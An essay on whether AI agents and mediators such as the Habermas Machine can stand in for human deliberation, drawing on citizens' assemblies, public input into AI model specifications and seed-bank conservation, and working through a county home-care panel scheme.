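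The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. Reasoning might have brought the models closer to people, but it doesn't always. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models and people about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit such as heavy drinking. Models and people agreed almost exactly on how responsible that patient was for the habit. But most people would give the kidney to the other patient, whereas models usually preferred to choose at random. Turning reasoning on didn't move the models' choices closer to people's and, if anything, moved them further away. Choosing at random may be more ethical, but models that did so would still misrepresent most of the people they spoke for.

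None of these experiments combined two-hour interviews with a real deliberation. In a fairer test, researchers would interview several hundred people, build an agent from each interview, and then put the people and the agents through the same event.

### What Habermolt's agents wrote

Habermolt's agents start from interviews, but their users never meet to debate the same questions, so nobody can compare the agents' outcomes with the users' own. Low and colleagues instead tested whether agents with different users wrote similar opinions, which would be a sign of trouble. They scored the similarity of each pair of opinions in the same debate, with 1 meaning the same content.

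Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity to one another of 0.745. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions from memory opened with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran on their own software, probably with a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive.

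The agents seem to have filled gaps in their memories with the model's standard answer. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may have more unusual views to begin with. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree. But where an agent's memory has a gap, the user may have no view at all, and the standard answer is then counted as a vote that nobody has considered.

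Users rarely correct their agents, even though Habermolt emails them every week about an action that may have misrepresented them. When someone does make a change, the platform can't distinguish a mistake by the agent from a shift in the user's views, which may be a sign that deliberation has worked.

### Polite discussions among similar agents

Most of these studies measure opinions one at a time. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) uses a measure that political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies to score how well a group's reasons fit its conclusions. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies before and after discussion. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate the correlation between the two people's ratings of the considerations and the correlation between their policy rankings. The group's score is 1 minus twice the average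 difference between the two correlations.

Suppose two residents are discussing what to do about an old bridge. They agree strongly about which considerations matter, with a correlation of 0.8, but their rankings of the options are unrelated, with a correlation of 0. Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, which suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected their reasons to their choice. If both correlations were 0.8, the score would be 1. It would also be 1 if both were −0.5, because the residents would then disagree about the bridge as much as they did about the reasons. They can therefore score well by understanding their disagreement, even if they never resolve it.

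Flechtner draws on 1,980 runs with groups of five agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies and 11 combinations of models and settings. In a third of the runs, the agents skipped the discussion for comparison. The agents' discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and justification, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll. But the fit between reasons and conclusions rose by only about 0.03, even when the instructions explained what good deliberation involves. In the human assemblies it rose by about 0.10.

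The agents improved most on a proposed bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their scores fell on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala and on healthcare reform in Switzerland. With only 12 topics, the size of the overall gain is very uncertain. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if agents can organise practical considerations but add little where people disagree about what matters.

The agents' initial answers were also, on average, only about a third as far apart as those of people in the assemblies. During the discussion, people's answers moved closer together, while the agents' moved slightly further apart. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly took turns adding detail to a view they already shared.

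To give the agents different views in a pilot of 60 debates, Flechtner wrote profiles based on clusters of real assembly members' answers. The agents started further apart than people do, but the fit between their reasons and conclusions still did not improve. By the end, they agreed more about the considerations but no more about the policies, whereas people in the assemblies had converged most on policies. Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their reasons to suit their preferences. They might also have accepted one another's points without treating them as strong enough to change the decision, as people sometimes do. A pilot on three topics can't distinguish these explanations.

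The study's two rounds of text were much shorter than a citizens' assembly. It used models from late 2025, but Jang and colleagues found comparable problems in newer ones. Their results also show why transcripts are a poor guide, since groups in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on nearly every measure of discussion quality as groups in which some did.

Both papers describe such debates as a useful source of arguments for people to consider. An agent can suggest an objection that a panel has missed, and the panel can judge it whether or not any real citizen would have raised it.

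### Would a perfect prediction have authority?

If a future model could predict exactly what each member of the Shin-Kori panel would conclude, a government could save the cost of holding the panel. But it is less clear that the government could tell the public that citizens had made the recommendation.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar problem in a 1973 essay on John Rawls. Rawls had argued that just principles are those that people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting without knowing its value. On Monday he would have sold it for $100 if someone had asked. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth much more. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday, since he never actually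 agreed.

Dworkin accepted that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to a good argument. If people would have agreed to a rule under fair conditions, the rule may well be fair, and its fairness is a reason to follow it. An accurate model could be useful in the same way. If it predicted that most citizens would support the reactors after hearing both sides, officials who opposed them would have reason to re-examine their case, though they would still have to defend the final decision as their own.

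Deliberative polls blur the distinction because they are partly hypothetical too. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that these polls show what the public would think if it were better informed, rather than what it actually thinks. Several hundred people considered the Shin-Kori reactors on behalf of a country of about 50 million. A defender of models can fairly ask why a government may listen to a small sample of citizens but not to an accurate simulation of all of them.

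Part of the answer is that the panel's members had reached their conclusions themselves and could explain them to other citizens. The panel also only advised the elected government, which remained responsible for the decision. Revel and Pénigaud would allow AI summaries of public opinion a similar role, helping people understand one another but never binding them. They doubt that a public has a single will that the right method could discover, since any result depends partly on how the question is asked and how the answers are combined. If so, even a perfect model could predict only what one particular procedure would produce, and people would still have to choose the procedure.

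The best defence of AI representatives is that people already rely on human ones in ordinary politics. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers) observes that representative democracy exists because people can't all be present for every decision. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenant who speaks for the neighbours on a building committee. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes that every citizen have an AI agent that votes on each new law according to its owner's preferences. People already obey laws that their member of parliament supported without asking them, and an agent that had interviewed them for two hours would probably know their opinions much better than the member does.

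But members of parliament get their authority from voters, who elected them and can replace them at the next election, not from knowing what voters think. That is why a member who misjudges a district can vote in parliament and a pollster who understands it perfectly can't. An agent also needs people's authorisation, however accurate it is, and they can give it much as they give a relative power of attorney or let someone vote their shares. Dworkin's objection is weak when a user knowingly appoints an agent, because the consent is real, but strong when a government simulates its citizens without asking them.

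Users' consent has to cover what the agent actually does. Habermolt's users chose to have an agent and can withdraw any opinion it posts, which is more control than voters have over a member of parliament. But they may not know that a debate is happening, and few check. A human representative can also be questioned in public, lose the job, and be subject to the resulting law. If an agent casts a foolish vote, its user, developer and platform can each blame the others. Jarrett and colleagues say they trained their agents for simulation and do not advocate using them as "substitutes for human accountability in decision-making".

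Even an accurate agent with its user's consent does not reproduce what deliberation does to the people who take part. More than a third of the Shin-Kori panel began without an opinion, and nearly all of them ended with one. A perfect model could have reported those opinions in advance, but the people would still have been undecided. Those who wanted to halt construction would not have spent three days with people who disagreed, or heard their reasons. Low and colleagues acknowledge that agents do most of the deliberating in Habermolt. Users might change their minds after reading a winning statement, but the platform provides no way to determine whether the statement was the cause.

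This argument also has limits. A real panel directly changes only the few people who take part, and nearly everyone in South Korea missed the Shin-Kori sessions. Without an agent, a tenant who works nights may have no say. The argument is therefore strongest against using agents to replace deliberation that would otherwise take place, and much weaker against using them for people who would have had no say.

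Repeatedly replacing real panels with models could also change the judgments that later models have to predict. People who have served on a panel take what they learned into later disputes at work, at home and in politics. If models replaced every panel, they would be predicting the judgments of people with less and less experience of deliberating. The predictions might remain accurate, just as the assistant in Tomašev and colleagues' equations stays close to a user who is falling further behind.

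## What keeping values in living use would require

A society could use models heavily and still keep its people practised at judging if enough of them kept deciding things for themselves. Nobody knows how many is enough, but keeping values in living use depends on a few conditions that a town, a court or an AI developer could start checking now.

### Conditions that someone could check

For values to stay in living use, people have to make real decisions and live with the results. Parents on a school board who adopt a harsh attendance rule, for example, soon hear about it from other parents. A town could measure this by counting how many of its disputes over school places, building permits and home care are settled by residents through a vote or a ruling, and how many of those residents the outcome affects. A consultation that the council always ignores would not count, and neither would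 a debate between AI representatives whose posts their users rarely check.

Groups also need enough members, and enough variety among them, to disagree. If a fifth of the public holds some view, a random group of five has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of including nobody who holds it. An assembly of 99 will almost certainly include someone who does, but it still has a 37% chance of missing a view that only 1% of people hold. Even if membership stays the same, variety can disappear when every group consults the same model first. American farmers faced a similar risk in 1970, when most of their maize shared one inherited weakness. The leaf blight that followed destroyed almost 710 million bushels, according to *The Potential of Payment for Ecosystem Services for Crop Wild Relative Conservation* (Tyack, Dempewolf and Khoury, 2020). To check for variety, organisers could give the same cases to two groups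 before either has seen a model's answers, and record how often the groups disagree.

Experienced people have to teach newcomers directly, because some of what they know may never reach the written record. Zoo honeyeaters, for example, learned the wild song only when they had live tutors. A hospital could track this teaching by counting the new ethics committee members who have served with someone who judged cases before the hospital adopted the AI. That number can fall to zero while the archive of past cases keeps growing.

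Developers need to keep updating their models with new judgments from people. They should record the date of each judgment and whether the person had already seen an AI's answer, since the new data may otherwise do little more than repeat the model's own answers. They should also keep older versions usable and save their training data, because an update during a public panic could otherwise erase the record of what people valued before it.

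Measuring agreement between people and a model would not detect these failures, because both can fall behind changing conditions together. Organisers would also have to test the practice itself. They could put known mistakes into some of a model's draft decisions and count how many the group catches, or track how many appeals succeed. These figures would need interpretation, since a court may have few successful appeals because its judges are excellent or because litigants have given up.

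### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine uses a learned value model but leaves the final choice to the people it models. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on more than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. Each group considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and members had five minutes to write a short opinion in private.

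A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements. A second model, called a personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, given what that member wrote. It was trained on the rankings of earlier participants. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings and picks the drafts that people will see.

The rule compares drafts in pairs, which prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three members of a group want a compromise and two want a hard line. If the model has written three nearly identical compromises, each might be the first choice of one member, so the hard-line draft would win a count of first choices with two votes. When the drafts are compared in pairs, each compromise beats the hard-line draft three to two.

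The election is simulated up to this point, but the members now rank the surviving drafts themselves. Each member writes a short critique of the winner, the machine uses the critiques to produce new drafts, and the group ranks those as well. Finally, everyone chooses between the best early statement and the best revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes. If the model has wrongly predicted someone's preferences, that person can rank the statement low and explain what is wrong with it.

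In 75 groups, the researchers paid one member to act as mediator, with a large bonus for statements the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators were amateurs, so the result does not show that the machine would beat a professional. Criticism clearly helped, since 64% to 68% of final choices went to the revised statement. A further experiment showed that people were responding to the content of the revisions and not just to the extra effort they had put in.

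Members also came to agree more. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so an 80–20 split scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. It did not change in other groups, whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. It seemed to rise when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind. In 60% of rounds, participants said their views had not changed.

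A mediator that seeks agreement could easily ignore dissenters. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to the minority's average share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 36%, presumably because the people who disliked the first statement had the most to say about it.

Agreement is a doubtful goal for deliberation, though. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. That freedom was what mattered to Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after. The paper adds that people must be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. The machine can produce a statement that records a disagreement, which partly answers Volpe's objection, but participants cannot see how the model predicted their rankings.

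The experiments also fell short of living practice because nobody had to live under the voting age their group preferred. Participants had no direct contact with one another either, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so they could not ask a follow-up question or notice that someone was upset. The machine still uses people's judgment, but it removes most of their chances to learn from each other how to judge.

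### Participation, equality and quality

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), considers whether such a system could ease what James Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democracies want many people to take part, on equal terms and after careful thought, but they struggle to achieve all three at once. A referendum gives millions of people an equal vote but little discussion. A deliberative poll lets people discuss an issue carefully and as equals, but it includes only a few hundred of them. Online forums let everybody argue, but organised groups can dominate them.

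To increase participation, the researchers suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would produce a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for everyone. Residents could check their own table's statement before judging the others, which is easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. Nobody has tested this, and it could lose minority views. If 10% of residents hold a view and are spread evenly, each table has one of them. That lone supporter could be outvoted at every table, so a view with 100 supporters might never reach the next level.

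Large groups may also end up with statements too bland to use. Low and colleagues used the Habermolt platform to compare ten ways of producing a common statement. The platform's own method represented the agents best, but two AI judges rated its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on whether they were concrete enough to act on.

Equality depends largely on the reward model. If it predicts the preferences of people who write standard English more accurately than those of people who don't, the simulated election will represent the first group better. Tessler and colleagues propose showing participants the predictions and letting them correct the errors. This would let the people who know their own preferences best check the model. Habermolt's experience suggests that many won't make corrections unless they can do so in seconds while already taking part.

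The machine does no fact-checking, so a group that starts with false beliefs may get an eloquent statement of them. The follow-up considers adding briefings, expert evidence or an AI assistant that answers questions, but any of these could also steer the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) warns that replacing human moderators with machines can also make people less willing to take part.

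### Citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies meet several conditions that online experiments do not. Organisers choose residents at random to match the population, and the members spend several weekends questioning experts and talking to one another before they vote on recommendations. In 2023, Tessler's team ran a virtual version with 200 people, in three one-hour sessions without expert evidence. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

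Ireland has gone further than most countries in linking citizens' assemblies to real decisions. In 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Campaigners had worked towards that vote for decades, so the assembly was not solely responsible for the result, but it showed politicians that ordinary citizens would support a broader change than many of them had expected.

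A more recent case turned out differently. In 2021 another Irish assembly recommended replacing a passage in the constitution about mothers' "duties in the home" with text obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government proposed weaker wording, under which the state would only "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 74% of voters rejected that wording, and 68% rejected a companion proposal to recognise families not based on marriage.

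A perfect model of the assembly would have predicted its recommendation but been a poor guide to the referendum result. Some opponents wanted to keep the old text, while some disability campaigners thought the new one let the state avoid its duties. The government could not tell from the vote which objection mattered most, but people had raised both in public debate, and those who would live under the text made the final decision.

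Assemblies do less well on teaching, because members usually leave when the work is done and the next assembly starts with newcomers. Keeping a few experienced members on for the first weekends of the next assembly would help, but organisers would have to stop them from dominating it. Assemblies are also rare, and nearly all are national or local. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes an assembly representing all of humanity, independent of AI companies and governments, to decide how fast AI development should go.

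### Public input into AI constitutions

AI developers have asked the public for advice about their models' values but kept the decisions for themselves. In 2023, Anthropic and a partner organisation had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, then trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI later consulted people in many countries about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave.

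In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed conversations on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec and agreed with people about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

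To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns and test new wording. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed in one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the round led to new guidelines on political content.

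The public changed the document only where OpenAI agreed. OpenAI admits that it did not take the final proposals back to the participants. Participants also judged each example alone, without weighing one principle against another, and the requirement that they read English excluded most of the world. The exercise was closer to a careful survey than to deliberation, and it is better evidence of people's present values than of what they would conclude after arguing with one another.

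On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is close to the purpose of keeping values in use, but a model can follow this principle in every conversation while its users still stop consulting one another. OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its limits.

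Anthropic's process gives the public even less formal power. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits staff, outside reviewers and several Claude models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not establish who must approve changes to it. Anthropic does collect users' views. For its *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke to Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. A lawyer in Israel, who used AI to review contracts, asked, "am I losing my ability to read by myself?" Interviews can reveal such a worry, but they don't bring together the lawyers who share it to decide what to do about it.

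### Why conservationists use both methods

Conservationists usually protect plants both in their habitats and as frozen samples. Tyack and colleagues report that experts generally consider this combination the most reliable. Wild plants keep adapting, while frozen samples survive if someone ploughs up the habitat, and breeders anywhere can order them. *Plant Biodiversity and Genetic Resources Matter!* (Ebert and Engels, 2020) reports that one international network of seed banks sent out more than 1.1 million samples in ten years.

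Storing plants in collections and growing them in the field each protect against some disasters that the other doesn't. In an essay for Long Now (2024), Taras Grescoe describes how Russian shells hit the seed bank in Kharkiv, Ukraine, and burned tens of thousands of samples. The surviving seeds are now at a secret site farther west, while farmers still grow some of the country's crops in the field. In southern Italy, where a bacterium is killing ancient olive trees, the most promising remedy comes from wild olives that happened to grow on farmland. A collection would have contained those trees only if someone had thought them worth collecting.

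In a combined programme, collectors sample what farmers grow, date the samples and store duplicates in another country. Farmers keep planting and selecting, and the collectors return periodically for new samples. The seed bank supplies farmers who have lost their seed. AI developers already collect and store human judgments in great quantity, but they have put much less work into using those judgments to help people who are still deciding.

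### A worked example

Suppose a county receives 2,000 applications a year for publicly funded home care. Officials must decide how many hours each elderly applicant gets, which depends on how much care they expect the applicant's children to provide. A model drafts a ruling for each application based on earlier rulings.

It also has four panels of nine residents, chosen by lot and paid for their time. Members serve for two years, and half of each panel is replaced every year so that newcomers always sit with experienced members. The panels hear 200 applications picked at random, 40 of which go to two panels separately. Each panel records its ruling and reasons before seeing the model's draft, then reads the draft and makes a final decision, which the family receives. Staff visit the families six months later and report back to the panel.

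The county stores each first ruling, the final ruling, the reasons and any dissent. It also keeps a working copy of every year's model in two places. It retrains the model on the first rulings, because the model has not influenced them directly. Comparing them with the final rulings shows how often the model's draft changed a panel's mind.

With 200 cases a year, the county can estimate fairly well how often panels would differ from the model. If the true rate is 10%, a year's sample will usually give a figure between 6% and 14%. The 40 shared cases show how often panels differ from each other, but the county would need several years of them for a reliable figure. If two panels disagree in 15% of cases, a model that differs from a panel in 15% is doing about as well as another panel would.

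| What the county notices | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The model differs from panels much more often than panels differ from each other | Staff retrain it on recent first rulings |
| Visits find that a type of ruling has harmed families | A panel reviews the rule, and staff check the model's drafts for the same mistake |
| Panels treat similar applicants differently | The model lists the conflicting cases, and the panels explain or change their rulings |
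| Rulings move sharply away from those of an older model | The panels read the earlier reasons and answer them before the change takes effect |
| Panels catch fewer mistakes planted in the drafts | The county gives them more cases and more training |

For instance, the model might count a son who works from home as available to look after his father during the day. Visits reveal that several such sons have lost their jobs, so the panels stop making that assumption, and the next model learns from their rulings. A few years later, after a budget scare, the panels begin to cut hours for anyone with a daughter living nearby. The older model still recommends the hours, and its records include an earlier panel's complaint that officials were counting on daughters and ignoring sons. The panels may decide that the county can't afford the hours, but they have to answer the complaint first.

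Neither side wins automatically. When a panel changes a rule, staff ask whether the model had represented the old rule incorrectly or the panel has changed its mind. Low and colleagues recommend making this distinction whenever users correct an agent. If the model was wrong, it needs repair. A change of mind is new evidence about values, and if it affects the whole county, the elected council should debate it in public.

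This design is untested and could fail. Panels might skim the cases, or learn to spot planted mistakes without getting better at judging. Members will also bring opinions they formed with the help of chatbots at home. After a few years, a county using the scheme could at least compare its complaints, appeals and the condition of its families with those in a neighbouring county that relies on the model alone.

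### Time and money

Deliberation can be slow. The follow-up by Tessler and colleagues describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States argued over the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new formula weighed ten factors and won wide praise, but the process took 20 years, while people died on the waiting list. An AI mediator might have shortened it by several years. Nobody would propose such a long process for 2,000 home-care applications, which is why the county's panels hear only a tenth of them.

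If each hearing takes an hour, the panels' 240 hearings use 2,160 hours of residents' time a year. At $25 an hour, that costs $54,000, or $27 per application, excluding staff and visits. This is a modest sum for a county, but some of the benefits go to other people. A developer could use the rulings to improve a model it sells elsewhere, and future residents could draw on them long after the panel members have died.

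Farmers who keep old crops face the same problem. A breeder may not need their variety for decades and may then take another ten years to develop a new crop from it, so the farmer bears the cost of benefiting a stranger. Economists have proposed paying farmers to keep growing threatened varieties. In a competitive tender, each farmer or village names a price for doing so, and the scheme accepts the offers that conserve most for the money. Tyack and colleagues mention such tenders in Zambia for wild relatives of crops at field edges. An international treaty also requires companies to pay into a shared fund if they breed a commercial variety from seed in its common pool and then restrict others from using that variety for research and breeding.

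AI companies could similarly pay into a fund for panels whenever they train commercial models on the panels' rulings. The fund should pay members for attending, whatever they conclude, and someone other than the company should choose them. Otherwise, a company would be tempted to fund panels that agreed with its model. Payment could also attract people who care only about the fee, as MacIntyre's young chess player cared only about candy. Many projects to support farmers have achieved little beyond what the farmers were already doing, so funders should first find out which practices would lapse without help.

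### Doing by hand what a model does better

An applicant has a real complaint if they receive a worse ruling than a model would have given so that residents can practise making decisions. The county's panels reduce this problem by reading the model's draft before making the final decision, so the applicant benefits from both the draft and the panel's judgement. But panels will still sometimes overrule a draft that was better than their own decision.

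Whether a model is "better" than people at a task depends partly on whether people can check its answers. If it adds up an applicant's income more reliably than they do, the county should let it, because anyone can check the total. The same goes for spotting that two panels have treated similar families differently. People can't check a judgment about how much a daughter owes her father in this way. They could come to trust a model's judgment on that question too, but they would need some experience of judging such cases to know whether their trust was reasonable.

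The work should not always fall on the same people. Women already provide most unpaid care, and a volunteer panel would probably draw mostly retired people with free evenings. Choosing panel members by lot, paying them and providing childcare spreads the burden more evenly, as some countries try to do with jury service. Conservationists face a harsher version of this problem when they want poor farmers to keep growing a low-yielding crop for the world's benefit. Residents should be free to turn down a place on a panel, just as those farmers should be free to plant a modern variety if they prefer it.

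### Harmful customs

Support for living practices could also protect cruel ones. Families in much of China bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and mothers taught the custom directly to the young, which meets one of the conditions. But the girls who bore the pain had no say in the decision, and a practice that excludes those who suffer from it fails the condition that people decide and live with the results.

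Foot-binding declined quickly once families could stop without ruining their daughters' chances of marriage. From the late nineteenth century, missionaries and Chinese reformers founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Outsiders helped start the argument, and families put the new value into practice through the same marriage arrangements that had sustained the old one. A model of majority opinion in 1850 would have supported the custom, though a capable one might also have identified the few Chinese writers who had already condemned it.

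People who suffer under a custom may still defend it, and those who object may be afraid to speak. Panels therefore need protections they cannot vote away, such as the right to appeal to a court and to leave. Even these sometimes fail. American slavery ended only after a war, over the objections of slaveholders, and waiting for them to correct their own practice would have been indefensible.
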